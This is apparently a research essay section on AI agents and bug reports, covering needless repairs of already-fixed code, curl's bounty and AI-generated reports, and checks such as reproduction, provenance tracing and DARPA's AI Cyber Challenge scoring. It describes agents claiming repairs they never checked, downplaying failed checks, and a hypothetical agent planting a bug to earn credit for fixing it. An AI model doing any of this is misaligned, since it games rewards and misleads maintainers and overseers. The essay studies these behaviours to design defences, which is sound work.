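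They also argue that a lack of time can't fully explain the unfixed bugs, because then those bugs would resemble the fixed ones. This is a reasonable argument against overwork as the explanation, but a much weaker one against ignorance, since maintainers can't have judged a bug unimportant if they never heard of it. Many of the bugs the agents found are probably minor, since nobody had noticed them in years of use. But a rare wrong answer in a calculation can be serious because nobody notices it.

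The most direct test would be to report the findings and see which ones maintainers fix, as has happened on a large scale with AI-written reports to projects such as curl, a data transfer tool. Another agent's opinion would be a poor substitute, because agents may agree about which bugs to report and still be wrong about which ones matter. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with one another about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, and other models tended to find the same listed bugs as Luna.

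This is a problem for a scheme that pays for bugs, whichever explanation is right. A judge who demands a reproduction and pays for every real bug would pay for about 85 of every 100 findings, while maintainers would have chosen to fix about 7 of them in 18 months. The agent could flood the project with paid work without inventing, exaggerating or causing any bugs.

### Why this looks like habit

None of these tests rewarded the agent for finding or fixing a problem, so it gained nothing from needless edits and false reports. The simplest explanation is therefore a habit from earlier training, together with ordinary error. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise suspect reinforcement learning, because most of its coding tasks require a change. However, none of the studies compared models trained on different mixtures of sound and broken code, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

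In about a quarter of the FixedBench runs in which Sonnet 4.6 went on to edit the code, it acknowledged that the bug was already gone. This also fits habit better than a scheme to collect rewards, because an agent that wanted credit for a repair would have good reason to hide that there was nothing left to fix.

The effect of permission is harder to interpret, because an agent that edits out of habit might stop when told it may, but so might an agent that was trying to work out what its grader wanted. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agent believes will count as success. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the agent's beliefs about the grader while keeping its instructions the same, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

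The habit of making needless repairs could still turn into something worse if training rewarded it. Suppose a company trains its agent on a mixture of tickets, some for live bugs and some for bugs already fixed, with a point for each repair and nothing for correctly reporting that the bug is gone. Agents might plant bugs too rarely for training to reinforce it, but needless repairs are already common. If an agent edits working code in 35 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, about 97 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one such edit. The true share would be lower, because an agent often does the same thing each time it tries a task, but training would still have plenty of needless repairs to reward.

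## Records from bug bounties and live software projects

The data transfer tool curl provides the best public record of what people report for money, whereas benchmarks measure what agents report without pay. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, estimates in *The pressure* that it has about thirty billion installations worldwide.

curl ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. Its security team judged the reports and fixed the real bugs, and from 2021 the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded program, paid the rewards. A reporter could claim the money only after the team had closed and published the report (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026).

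The team confirmed 87 vulnerabilities in those years, and reporters earned over $100,000. False reports were common from the start. By January 2024, the team had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs. The other 274, or 66 percent, described neither. Stenberg didn't consider this a serious problem at the time, because most bad reports were easy to recognise.

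### The fall in 2025

The share of submitted reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025. Some reports described flaws that couldn't exist. One from May 2025 claimed a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. Brockmeier writes that it came with a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function named in the report didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake.

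Obvious AI output explains only a small part of the fall in the share of genuine reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that it made up about 20 percent of that year's reports, and that about 5 percent of all reports were genuine. Without the obvious AI reports, the genuine share would still have been only about 6 percent. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many other reporters who hid their use of it better. He also suggested that researchers had already found the easiest flaws, which fits the numbers fairly well. The team received 2 to 2.5 times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, so extra invalid reports alone would have cut a 15 percent share to between 6 and 7.5 percent. Since the share fell below 5 percent, the number of genuine reports probably fell too.

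Reporters also inflated real problems. Stenberg complained about people who twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at length, but rarely helped to fix it. He blamed the $10,000 reward for the number of reports labelled "critical".

People reported ordinary bugs as security vulnerabilities before they had language models to help them. In 2022, a bug reporter found that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop and called this a vulnerability. Stenberg judged it an annoying bug, because it seriously affected only applications that already let a server stall a transfer forever. The reporter disagreed. Honest people can differ over such a case, but only the reporter stood to earn money if it was classed as a vulnerability.

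Many of those who sent false reports may have believed them. In July 2025, Stenberg thought many of them wanted to help and had trusted a chatbot. By January 2026, he was more inclined to suspect bad faith. The fake debugger output doesn't prove that the reporter was lying, because a language model can produce such output and its user may pass it on without reading it.

People may still send a report unchecked because of the money. Even a small chance of $500 justifies sending a report that a chatbot writes for almost nothing, according to the break-even formula. False reports sent for that reason count as manufactured, but the team can't tell them from honest mistakes.

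### What it costs to read the reports

In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of staff time per report. The table multiplies these figures by the number of reports the team had to read for each real vulnerability. The middle estimate assumes 3.5 hours per report.

| Period | Confirmation rate | Reports per real vulnerability | Hours, low estimate | Hours, middle estimate | Hours, high estimate |
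| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 15% | 6.7 | 10 | 23 | 80 |
| 2025 | 5% | 20 | 30 | 70 | 240 |
| April 2026 | 15.5% | 6.5 | 10 | 23 | 77 |

The true figure for 2025 probably lies between the low and middle estimates, since Stenberg mentioned the longer times as exceptions. The table leaves out the work of fixing the flaw and writing it up. It also applies the 2025 times to every period, which probably overstates the figures for earlier years, when bad reports were easier to dismiss.

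The bounty paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 70 hours of reading would cost $3,500, about three times as much. A security team of seven bore that cost, rather than the reporters or the Internet Bug Bounty. Some members of the team might have only three hours a week for curl.

When the reports improved in 2026, finding each real vulnerability took less reading, but the team's total work grew. In the first half of 2025, the team received an average of two reports a week, which took 7 hours a week by the middle estimate. By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, it was receiving more than one report a day, which would take at least 25 hours a week. The team was so overloaded that it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026.

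### Did the money cause the flood?

Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive for "made up lies". At the same time, he moved the reporting channel from HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties, to GitHub. On 4 February, he said early data suggested the change might make little difference. Later that month, he wrote that the inflow of reports had fallen substantially, but he wondered whether the move to GitHub was partly responsible. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

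The reports then got much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmation rate at 15–16 percent in April, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. The confirmation rate alone is not enough to conclude that the bounty had been attracting the junk reports or that ending it solved the problem.

The report counts don't support this. The table gives rough figures derived from Stenberg's rates, with the number of reports in 2024 set to 100.

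| Period | Paid? | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Yes | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | Yes | 225 | 11 | 214 |
| Spring 2026 | No | 450 | 70 | 380 |

After the payments ended, the total number of reports doubled and the number of real findings rose about sixfold. If ending the payments had just driven away people with false reports, the total would have fallen and real findings would have stayed about the same. Ending a reward for real vulnerabilities is also very unlikely to make people find six times as many. Stenberg credits better AI tools. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

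The number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities also rose, but far more of them now described ordinary bugs. Reports of ordinary bugs made up about 43 percent of all reports in 2026, compared with 19 percent up to January 2024. Some of the other reports must be duplicates, since people using similar tools find the same flaws.

Other projects' experience also suggests that money wasn't the main cause. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers stayed mostly flat or fell slightly over the four quarters in which curl's rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk in February 2026, an audience member said their project had seen a 600 percent increase in such reports even though it had never offered a bounty.

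Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, also had a surge in reports soon afterwards. According to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project, Node.js had received 352 reports in two years, or about 15 a month. Reports jumped to 4.6 times their previous level in February 2026, and 65 arrived in March. Node.js still had a bounty for nearly all of this time, while curl had none. According to the foundation's update for the first quarter (OpenJS Foundation, 2026), most of the reports described bugs worth fixing, though not vulnerabilities. A change in the tools would explain why both projects began to receive more useful reports within weeks of each other.

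Payment may still explain why some programmes kept receiving junk after the tools had improved. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March. Most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying for reports in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". At the time, curl, which no longer paid, was receiving its best reports in years.

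Log4j, a widely used tool for recording what a program does, is a closer comparison because it kept its bounty. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, a maintainer, ppkarwasz (2026), counted 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025 and 50 in the next three months. Perhaps one in twenty described a real issue, even a minor one.

*Lessons from Log4Shell*, by Karwasz, gives a later count of 140 reports to Log4j's programme and 10 resulting CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws). Three of the CVEs came from the first 32 reports. If the other seven came from the next 108, about 6 percent of those later reports were confirmed, a rate far below curl's. This is weak evidence that paying for reports keeps the confirmation rate down, because Log4j's rate was already lower than curl's and the team may not have published every real flaw yet.

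In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, Rice reports that submissions across all the programmes HackerOne hosts reached 46,947 in March 2026, up 76 percent in a year, while the share of valid, exploitable findings stayed at about 25 percent. Rice co-founded HackerOne, which sells services for handling such reports. An average over so many programmes can also hide a fall in one and a rise in another.

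Curl still rewards anyone whose report is confirmed with public credit, which Stenberg had earlier called a possible "feather in the hat" for a security researcher. Someone building a reputation may have almost as much reason to exaggerate a flaw as someone seeking $500.

This evidence suggests that better tools produced the rise in real findings, while the end of payments may have helped to reduce invented ones. Researchers could separate the two effects because projects stopped paying at different times. Curl stopped at the end of January, the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new claims on 27 March, and Nextcloud set 22 April as its deadline, while Log4j kept paying. If money attracts invented reports, their weekly number should fall at each project after its own date. If better tools explain the drop, it should happen everywhere at about the same time, including at Log4j.

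Researchers could also follow individual accounts. If the people who sent junk in 2025 left, that would point to money, whereas if they began sending good reports, that would point to the tools. To test the effect of the reporting channel, a platform could randomly choose which of its projects continue to pay, while all of them keep the same reporting page. Existing comparisons are hard to interpret because the projects with the worst floods of junk were the first to stop paying, and random choice would prevent this.

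### What other programmes changed

The Internet Bug Bounty paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers had confirmed, fixed and published, and only to the first person who reported each one. The finder received 80 percent of the reward and the project received 20 percent. Under these rules, an invented flaw earned nothing unless it fooled the maintainers, but they didn't make it hard to submit one.

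HackerOne (2026) paused the Internet Bug Bounty for new submissions, explaining that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Stenberg's complaint in January was about false reports, but a project can also receive too many real ones. HackerOne (2026) found in its annual *Security Research Report* that reports of vulnerabilities in source code had tripled in a year, and that the backlog of valid reports of all kinds had grown by 131 percent.

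The pause also ended the bounty at Node.js. The project had no budget of its own for rewards, so it stopped paying but continued to accept reports on HackerOne, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

The TYPO3 project, which develops a system for managing websites, said it had stopped paying for bug reports in order to receive fewer of them (TYPO3, 2026). Many of the reports were duplicates or concerned flaws of low to medium severity. The project had already spent its bounty budget for the year, which suggests that many reports were real enough to earn money. Nextcloud also stopped its bounty program and blamed generic AI reports, in a message that a recipient posted as ph00lt0 in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*. The organisers of a bounty for the cryptocurrency Zcash closed it too, and complained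 of speculative, duplicated and hallucinated submissions in *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*.

Other programmes kept paying but required more proof. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar*, reporters must now supply a working proof of concept that demonstrates harm, and the company will close reports on subjects it has already ruled out. GitHub also now gives branded merchandise instead of money for findings that lead to an improvement but pose no significant risk, which reduces the gain from reporting many trivial problems.

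Google's programme for open-source software began to require stronger evidence for some reports, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) attributes this to AI-generated reports that included hallucinated details of how an attacker could trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. For the Chrome browser, Google cut its standard rewards and asked for short reports containing only a reproduction and the files needed to check it. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that AI had made long write-ups "effortless" to produce.

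After receiving more than 30 invalid reports between 15 December and 15 January, Node.js began to require a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of a reporter's record. People below the threshold can still contact the security team through a chat service. Node.js also began to require reproductions in JavaScript, because volunteers had been translating examples from other languages before they could test them. HackerOne revised its code of conduct too. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, the company explains that reporters are responsible for what they submit, even if a tool wrote the first draft.

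Log4j's maintainers proposed to sort reports quickly into serious and questionable ones, and the questionable ones might wait for months. Karwasz, one of the maintainers, planned to spend no more than 20 percent of his Log4j time on such reports. This protects the maintainers' time, but a real flaw that is badly described may also wait for months.

These announcements explain why the programmes changed their rules but include no measurements of how well each rule works. Most of the rules target invented or trivial flaws, and none addresses whether the reporter caused the flaw.

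### AI companies' audits of curl

Bounty reports reflect the behaviour of both the AI tool and the person using it. Companies have also scanned curl with their own models and sent the results to the curl team, with no bounty on offer. These audits make it easier to see how well the tools rate severity.

In May 2026, curl received a report from Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent several hours examining them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

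According to the report's note on its method, AI agents read the files, and the main session then inspected the source code again before recording each finding. So "confirmed" meant that the reporter had checked its own work. The problem mostly affected the security claims. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits then spent a week on curl in collaboration with OpenAI. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg describes a list of 22 issues, one of which the team treated as a confirmed vulnerability. The rest were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The issues varied in severity, so one in 22 isn't a fair measure of how often the engineer overstated a flaw.

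The largest sample came in November 2026 from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source projects. It sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. Anthropic had graded one of the 45 as medium severity and the others as low. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg gives the curl team's initial verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
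| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Only four of the 45 findings described no real problem, so the scanner rarely invented problems. Its main error was overstating real ones. Under curl's old bounty, the five confirmed flaws would have earned $2,500 at the minimum rate. If the judge had accepted Anthropic's grades without checking, the 45 findings would have earned at least $22,500.

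Part of the gap comes from the curl team's recent decision to reject more of the least likely problems. A year earlier, it might have accepted some of the 36 as minor vulnerabilities. But Stenberg still thinks the reports classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he says AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into. PROBE found something similar when it compared agents' findings with the bugs that maintainers chose to fix.

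Nobody paid Anthropic for each finding, so these are errors of judgment or habit rather than problems manufactured for reward. A scanner looking for vulnerabilities may treat every fault it finds as a vulnerability. The same tendency would become profitable under a bounty, even if the model had no information about the payment.

Reporters who misjudge severity also seem to rate it too high almost every time. When curl began to handle minor flaws in public in October 2026, some people worried that reporters would underrate a serious flaw and expose it. Stenberg replied that the risk was low because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. If reporters were just bad at judging severity, they should sometimes guess too low. However, caution could produce the same pattern, since missing a dangerous flaw is usually worse than overrating a harmless one.

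A tool with a low confirmation rate can still be useful. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The curl team rated it high severity and moved its next release forward by two weeks. A team that ignored every report from a source with an 11 percent confirmation rate would miss flaws like this one.

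### Agents that open issues and submit fixes

In the curl record, AI wrote or helped write hundreds of reports, but people generally decided to send them. OSS Scanner came closer to working on its own, because it automatically emailed its findings with programs to reproduce them and, in many cases, suggested fixes. But it mainly reported problems, while Stenberg opened the public issues himself and curl's team judged the findings and usually had to write the final fixes.

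These records include bounty farming, in which people send many low-effort reports in the hope that one will pay. They include no case of an agent opening its own issues on a live project, submitting the fixes and earning a reward for them, and no confirmed case of an agent planting bugs so that it or its owner could collect a bounty. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that planting doesn't happen, because a planted flaw is real and can pass a bounty's checks.

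In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl, unlike some other projects, hadn't had a problem with low-quality AI-generated code changes. Around 200 automatic jobs test each proposed change, so nobody needs to spend time on one that fails, but there was no such filter for security reports.

Automatic tests don't catch everything. Node.js introduced a limit of 5,000 lines per proposed change, whether or not AI wrote it. The OpenJS Foundation explains that AI-assisted changes can look correct while hiding subtle differences in behaviour, and that nobody can properly review 50,000 lines at once. An agent could accidentally introduce a bug this way and later receive credit for fixing it.

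GitHub's CI Doctor both reports problems and proposes fixes, but the number of its changes that were merged shows only that people accepted them. Detecting problems the agent itself caused would require tracing each failure to the change behind it and checking whether the agent had made that change.

Curl has much of the information needed for such a check. For each confirmed vulnerability, the team determines when the flaw first appeared and publishes the affected versions with a link to the original report. The project's version history records the author of each change. More than 1,400 people have had changes merged into curl, so an outsider could in principle add a flaw and report it later. Researchers could count how often the person who reported a flaw had also introduced it, and test whether that happened more often while curl paid bounties.

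The check would miss anyone who used two accounts. Its results would also need careful interpretation for AI agents, because two strangers may use the same model, one to write code and the other to search that code for flaws. The model would then be finding its own mistakes, even though neither person planned it.

Failed repairs are easier to see. Of the nine vulnerabilities that Node.js fixed in its March 2026 security release, two came from incomplete fixes of earlier ones, according to the OpenJS Foundation. Under the Internet Bug Bounty's rules, a flaw that needed two rounds of repair could earn two rewards, with a fifth of each going to the project. Security fixes are often hard to get right the first time, and nothing suggests that anyone at Node.js left a flaw half-fixed to collect a second reward, though the release notes would look the same if someone had.

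The one finding that curl's team called completely wrong comes closest to an induced problem. OSS Scanner recommended replacing safe code with code that contained the vulnerability it was warning about. Curl's maintainers noticed and rejected the change. If they had accepted it, the next scan could have reported, with a working reproduction, a real flaw that the previous scan had caused.

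## Safeguards: proof that a problem is real and was there before

GitHub and Google now ask some bounty reporters for a reproduction that someone else can run. The same rule could apply to the ticket agent. Suppose the agent maintains a hotel's booking program and reports that a guest who stays from 30 April to 2 May pays for three nights instead of two. A judge, who may be a person or another program, could check the report like this:

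1. The agent submits a fix and a test. The test prices that stay and expects two nights.
2. The judge takes a clean copy of the current code from the project's own records and puts it on a machine that the agent can't reach.
3. The judge runs the test on this copy. It has to fail for the reason the agent gave, which means that the program has to charge for three nights.
4. The judge applies the fix and runs the test again. This time it has to pass.
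5. The judge restores the project's original tests, in case the fix altered them, and runs them all. Every test that passed before has to pass now.

Step 3 stops most invented problems. If the program already charges for two nights, the test passes at once and the agent has no fault to fix. The curl report with the fake debugger output would also have failed at this step.

Someone other than the agent has to run the test, because agents don't always describe their own results accurately. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) examined records of Claude Opus 4.5 trying to find and repair security flaws. In some failed runs, the agent claimed a successful repair without having checked it. In others, it emphasised the steps that had worked and played down the checks that had failed. Their grading system locks the test and build files so that an agent can't pass by editing them.

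### What a reproduction misses

A test can check for the wrong result. Suppose the agent mistakenly writes a test that requires a guest who arrives on 1 May and leaves on 4 May to be charged for four nights. The program correctly charges for three, so the test fails. The agent then changes the program to count the day of departure, and the test passes. Steps 3 and 4 show only that the test and the fix agree, and the same agent wrote both. Step 5 catches the error only if one of the project's own tests covers the length of a stay. Otherwise the judge accepts an invented problem, and a program that worked now overcharges guests.

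Security researchers partly avoid this difficulty by looking for crashes, which are rarely intended. They build the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it when, for example, it reads memory it shouldn't. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,507 real flaws that maintainers had already repaired. An agent's input counts only if it crashes the version from just before the repair but not the one from just after. The agent supplies neither the repair nor the definition of a fault, so it has much less opportunity to tailor one to the other.

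Even this rule rejects some real findings. Wang and colleagues investigated the inputs that crashed both versions and found 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws. A newly discovered flaw also has no maintainers' repair to compare against yet.

Reproducing a bug proves that it exists but doesn't show whether it matters. For example, a test can reliably reproduce a spelling mistake in the hotel's confirmation email. The curl team received reproductions with the findings from Anthropic's scanner and still classed most of the claimed vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs.

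Planted bugs may be the easiest to reproduce, because the agent knows which input triggers them. Wei and colleagues designed a self-play system that accepted a planted bug only if it could be reproduced.

### When did the fault begin?

A provenance check determines whether the fault existed before the agent began work. The judge runs the agent's test on the last version before that point, searches the history for the change that introduced the fault, and gives credit only if the fault predates the agent's work.

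Suppose the agent got access to the booking program on 1 March. On a Monday later that month, it submits a change called "tidy date handling", which adds a night to any stay that crosses the end of a month. That Thursday, it reports the overcharge and submits a fix. Here is what each check would show for this bug.

| Check | Code the judge runs | Nights charged | What the judge learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
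| Reproduction | Thursday's version | 3 | The fault is real |
| Reproduction | Thursday's version with the fix | 2 | The fix works |
| Provenance | The version from 28 February | 2 | The fault is new |
| Provenance | Versions in between | 3 from Monday's change onwards | The agent introduced the fault |

The agent earns its point if the judge sees only the first two rows, but earns nothing if the judge sees all four. The judge doesn't need to decide whether the agent planted the bug or introduced it by mistake. If the bug had been old, the February version would also have charged for three nights, and the agent would have earned the point.

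The history search takes few tests when the fault appears on every run. If the project has had 64 changes since February, the judge tests the version halfway through. If that version gives the right answer, the fault came later, and if not, it came earlier. Each test halves the number of changes that could have caused the fault, so six tests are enough. Wang and colleagues used the same halving method to find the change that repaired each flaw.

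A provenance check is easy to fool if it counts any test failure as proof that a bug is old. Suppose that on Monday the agent also renames the function that calculates prices, and its test uses the new name. The test fails on the February version because no function there has that name, and the agent is rewarded for the bug it planted. To show that the bug is old, the old version has to give the same wrong answer, so somebody may first have to adapt the test to the old code.

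An agent can pass even a careful check with a half-finished repair. Suppose an old bug overcharges for stays that cross the end of a month or a year, and both errors have the same cause. The agent repairs the first, closes the ticket, and reports the second a week later. Both tests fail on the February version, so both faults are older than the agent and it earns two points. To prevent this, the judge has to award only one point for each underlying cause.

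An agent can also trigger a fault that already existed. The code for group bookings may have contained a mistake for years while the feature was switched off. If the agent switches the feature on, the program starts to go wrong because of the agent's change, although somebody else wrote the faulty code. Withholding the reward for a fix seems harsh if a user had asked for the feature, but giving it would give the agent a reason to switch on broken features.

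If no test runs on the old code, a provenance check depends on reading the history, which is much less reliable. Paina and colleagues had to do this to choose the bugs for PROBE. For each repair, they traced the changed lines back to the code as it stood on 1 January 2025, allowing for renamed files and moved code. They dropped the 30 percent of candidates whose code they couldn't find in the old version. A coding agent with access to the full history then judged whether each remaining bug had been present, which removed another quarter.

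A second agent reviewed the final set and rejected 8.5 percent of the bugs because they were too recent, weren't actually bugs, or had a wrong description or location. One of the researchers rejected 12 bugs in a sample of 100, and the agent had rejected only 6 of those 12. Paina and colleagues concluded that the agent and the researcher agreed barely more often than they would by chance, and kept the whole set. An agent denied a reward on this kind of evidence might be denied it wrongly.

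### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of such rules was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 real programs and contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written.

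DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four ways to earn points.

| Submission | Maximum points | What the organisers checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | The input reliably crashes the program when the organisers run it |
| Patch | 6 | The patched program builds, passes its functional tests and withstands every known proof of at least one flaw |
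| Verdict on a report | 1 | The system is right about whether a flaw described by the organisers exists |
| Bundle | 7 | The proof, patch and report in it all concern the same flaw |

The first three lose up to half their value as the deadline approaches, and a bundle with a wrong pairing loses points instead of earning them.

The "every known proof" rule removes the reward for partial repairs. After the deadline, the organisers pooled all the inputs that they or any team had found for a flaw. A patch that blocked only its own team's input scored nothing if another team's input still caused a crash. A system could also score only one proof for each flaw, however many inputs it found. These rules work best when several competitors examine the same code, which is rare outside a competition.

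A system couldn't earn points by planting a flaw, because the organisers tested every proof and patch on their own copy of the code. The system's patches also never became part of the program it was searching. In a live project, an agent's accepted changes are part of the code it searches next, so the owner has to keep the version from before those changes and test proofs on it.

In 32 of the tasks, the systems received a program and a proposed change to it, and could score only for crashes that appeared once the change was made. This rule rewards new faults and excludes old ones, which is the reverse of a provenance check. A company could run the same comparison on its agent's changes and reward the agent only for crashes that happen without them.

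The points for verdicts address another weakness of the ticket scheme, which gives an agent nothing for correctly reporting that there is no problem. The organisers sent out 13 reports, 5 of which described flaws that didn't exist. A system earned as much for rejecting a false report as for endorsing a true one. Three teams, including the winners, endorsed reports mainly when they had found a matching crash, so they couldn't earn points on the false ones. Two of the teams that relied on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

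To discourage guessing, DARPA multiplied each system's score on a task by

$$1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of its submissions on that task that counted as accurate. A proof that didn't reproduce counted as inaccurate, and so did a patch that fixed nothing or duplicated another patch. Extra proofs of the same flaw didn't count either way. Neither did patches that failed the functional tests, since programmers normally try again after a failed test.

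The table shows the score of a hypothetical system that earns 30 points from ten accurate submissions on one task and then adds false ones.

| False submissions | Accuracy $r$ | Multiplier | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.999 | 29.98 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.94 | 28.1 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.68 | 20.5 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.34 | 10.3 |

The multiplier sharply lowers the score of a system that submits many wrong guesses, but barely affects one that submits a few. Two guesses would be worth making here even with only a 5 percent chance that one of them was right. A system with no accurate submissions on a task has no score to lose, so it can guess freely, but a single correct proof among 100 submissions would earn it at most 0.08 points. This seems about right for a competition with automatic judges. It would suit curl's security team less well, because volunteers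 there have to spend time on every false report.

The penalty decided second place. Theori, a security company, lost 16.3 points to it and finished third with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4. Without penalties, Theori would have finished about 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits. Second place paid $3 million and third paid $1.5 million. Only 31.7 percent of Theori's patches counted as accurate, mainly because its system sent bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Team Atlanta won easily with 392.8 points, largely because its system kept running while others broke down.

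According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 known flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, later counted 25. Each task cost about $152 on average.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

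The competition also let researchers measure how often automatic checks pass wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents a working proof of each of the 63 flaws and asked them to write patches. A version of Claude Code from August 2025 wrote patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human experts judged 20 of those patches wrong. A simpler agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts judged 26 of them wrong. For the more accurate finalists, Zhang and colleagues put the rate of wrong patches at 16 to 21 percent.

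Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash but left its cause. Some capped an endless loop at a fixed number of iterations without correcting the mistake that made it endless. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another patch deleted an instruction to release memory, so the program used more and more of it. That patch replaced one fault with another, which a later scan could report with a valid reproduction.

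Team Atlanta says a patch is only "likely correct" if the original proof no longer causes a crash, because a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug. For example, it could wrap a whole Java program in code that ignores every error. DARPA's rules forbid tricks like this, including fixing a program that releases the same memory twice by preventing it from releasing any memory. Enforcing this ban requires a person to read the patch, or at least better tests.

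Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses better tests. It reruns the original crash and also compares the patched program with the maintainers' repaired version on inputs that the agent hasn't seen. A patch that gave wrong colours would probably fail if those inputs included a suitable picture. But this works only for flaws that the maintainers have already repaired.

### How often agents can supply a reproduction

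In 2025, a strict reproduction requirement would have excluded most of what AI agents could find. Wang and colleagues gave agents the code and a written description of each flaw, and GPT-5 did best, reproducing 22 percent. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6 percent on the same benchmark, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Small differences between top scores mean little because, as the security company depthfirst explains in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, some apparent failures come from inconsistencies in the benchmark or from inputs that trigger a different bug.

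Shi and colleagues removed the description, so agents had to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and repair it. The table gives the percentage of 920 tasks in which each model completed each stage, with limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task.

| Stage | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The input crashes the program | 67.9 | 47.4 | 39.7 |
| The patch stops that crash | 66.2 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
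| The project's tests still pass | 65.9 | 43.8 | 37.9 |
| The patch also stops the crash the task was built around | 22.2 | 20.5 | 15.7 |

Most of the difficulty lies in the first stage. Without the $10 limit, Opus 4.6 produced a valid crash in 66.3 percent of tasks, so the budget limited its results as much as any lack of skill did. The last row shows that agents usually found and repaired a different flaw from the one the researchers had in mind. Shi and colleagues count these repairs as successes, and a project's owner would probably agree.

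Newer models do this cheaply. On CyberBench, which also withholds the description when agents look for flaws, the best model in November 2026 scored 80.4 percent across finding and patching combined. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3 percent at an average cost of 13 cents per task. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, so some low scores may come from models refusing security work.

These figures are shares of tasks, so they can't be read as confirmation rates. Every program in these benchmarks contains a flaw, so the benchmarks don't show what an agent submits when there is nothing to find. But the figures suggest that asking for a reproduction is now a modest demand, which makes a crash report without one more suspicious than it was in 2025.

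Some developers of AI bug-finders already supply evidence with their findings, as Anthropic did with curl. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex Security gives "validation evidence" for its findings, and Neowin reports that Codex Security's patches are for human review. The security company Kudu Dynamics coordinated disclosure of the real flaws from DARPA's final, so the systems didn't contact the maintainers directly.

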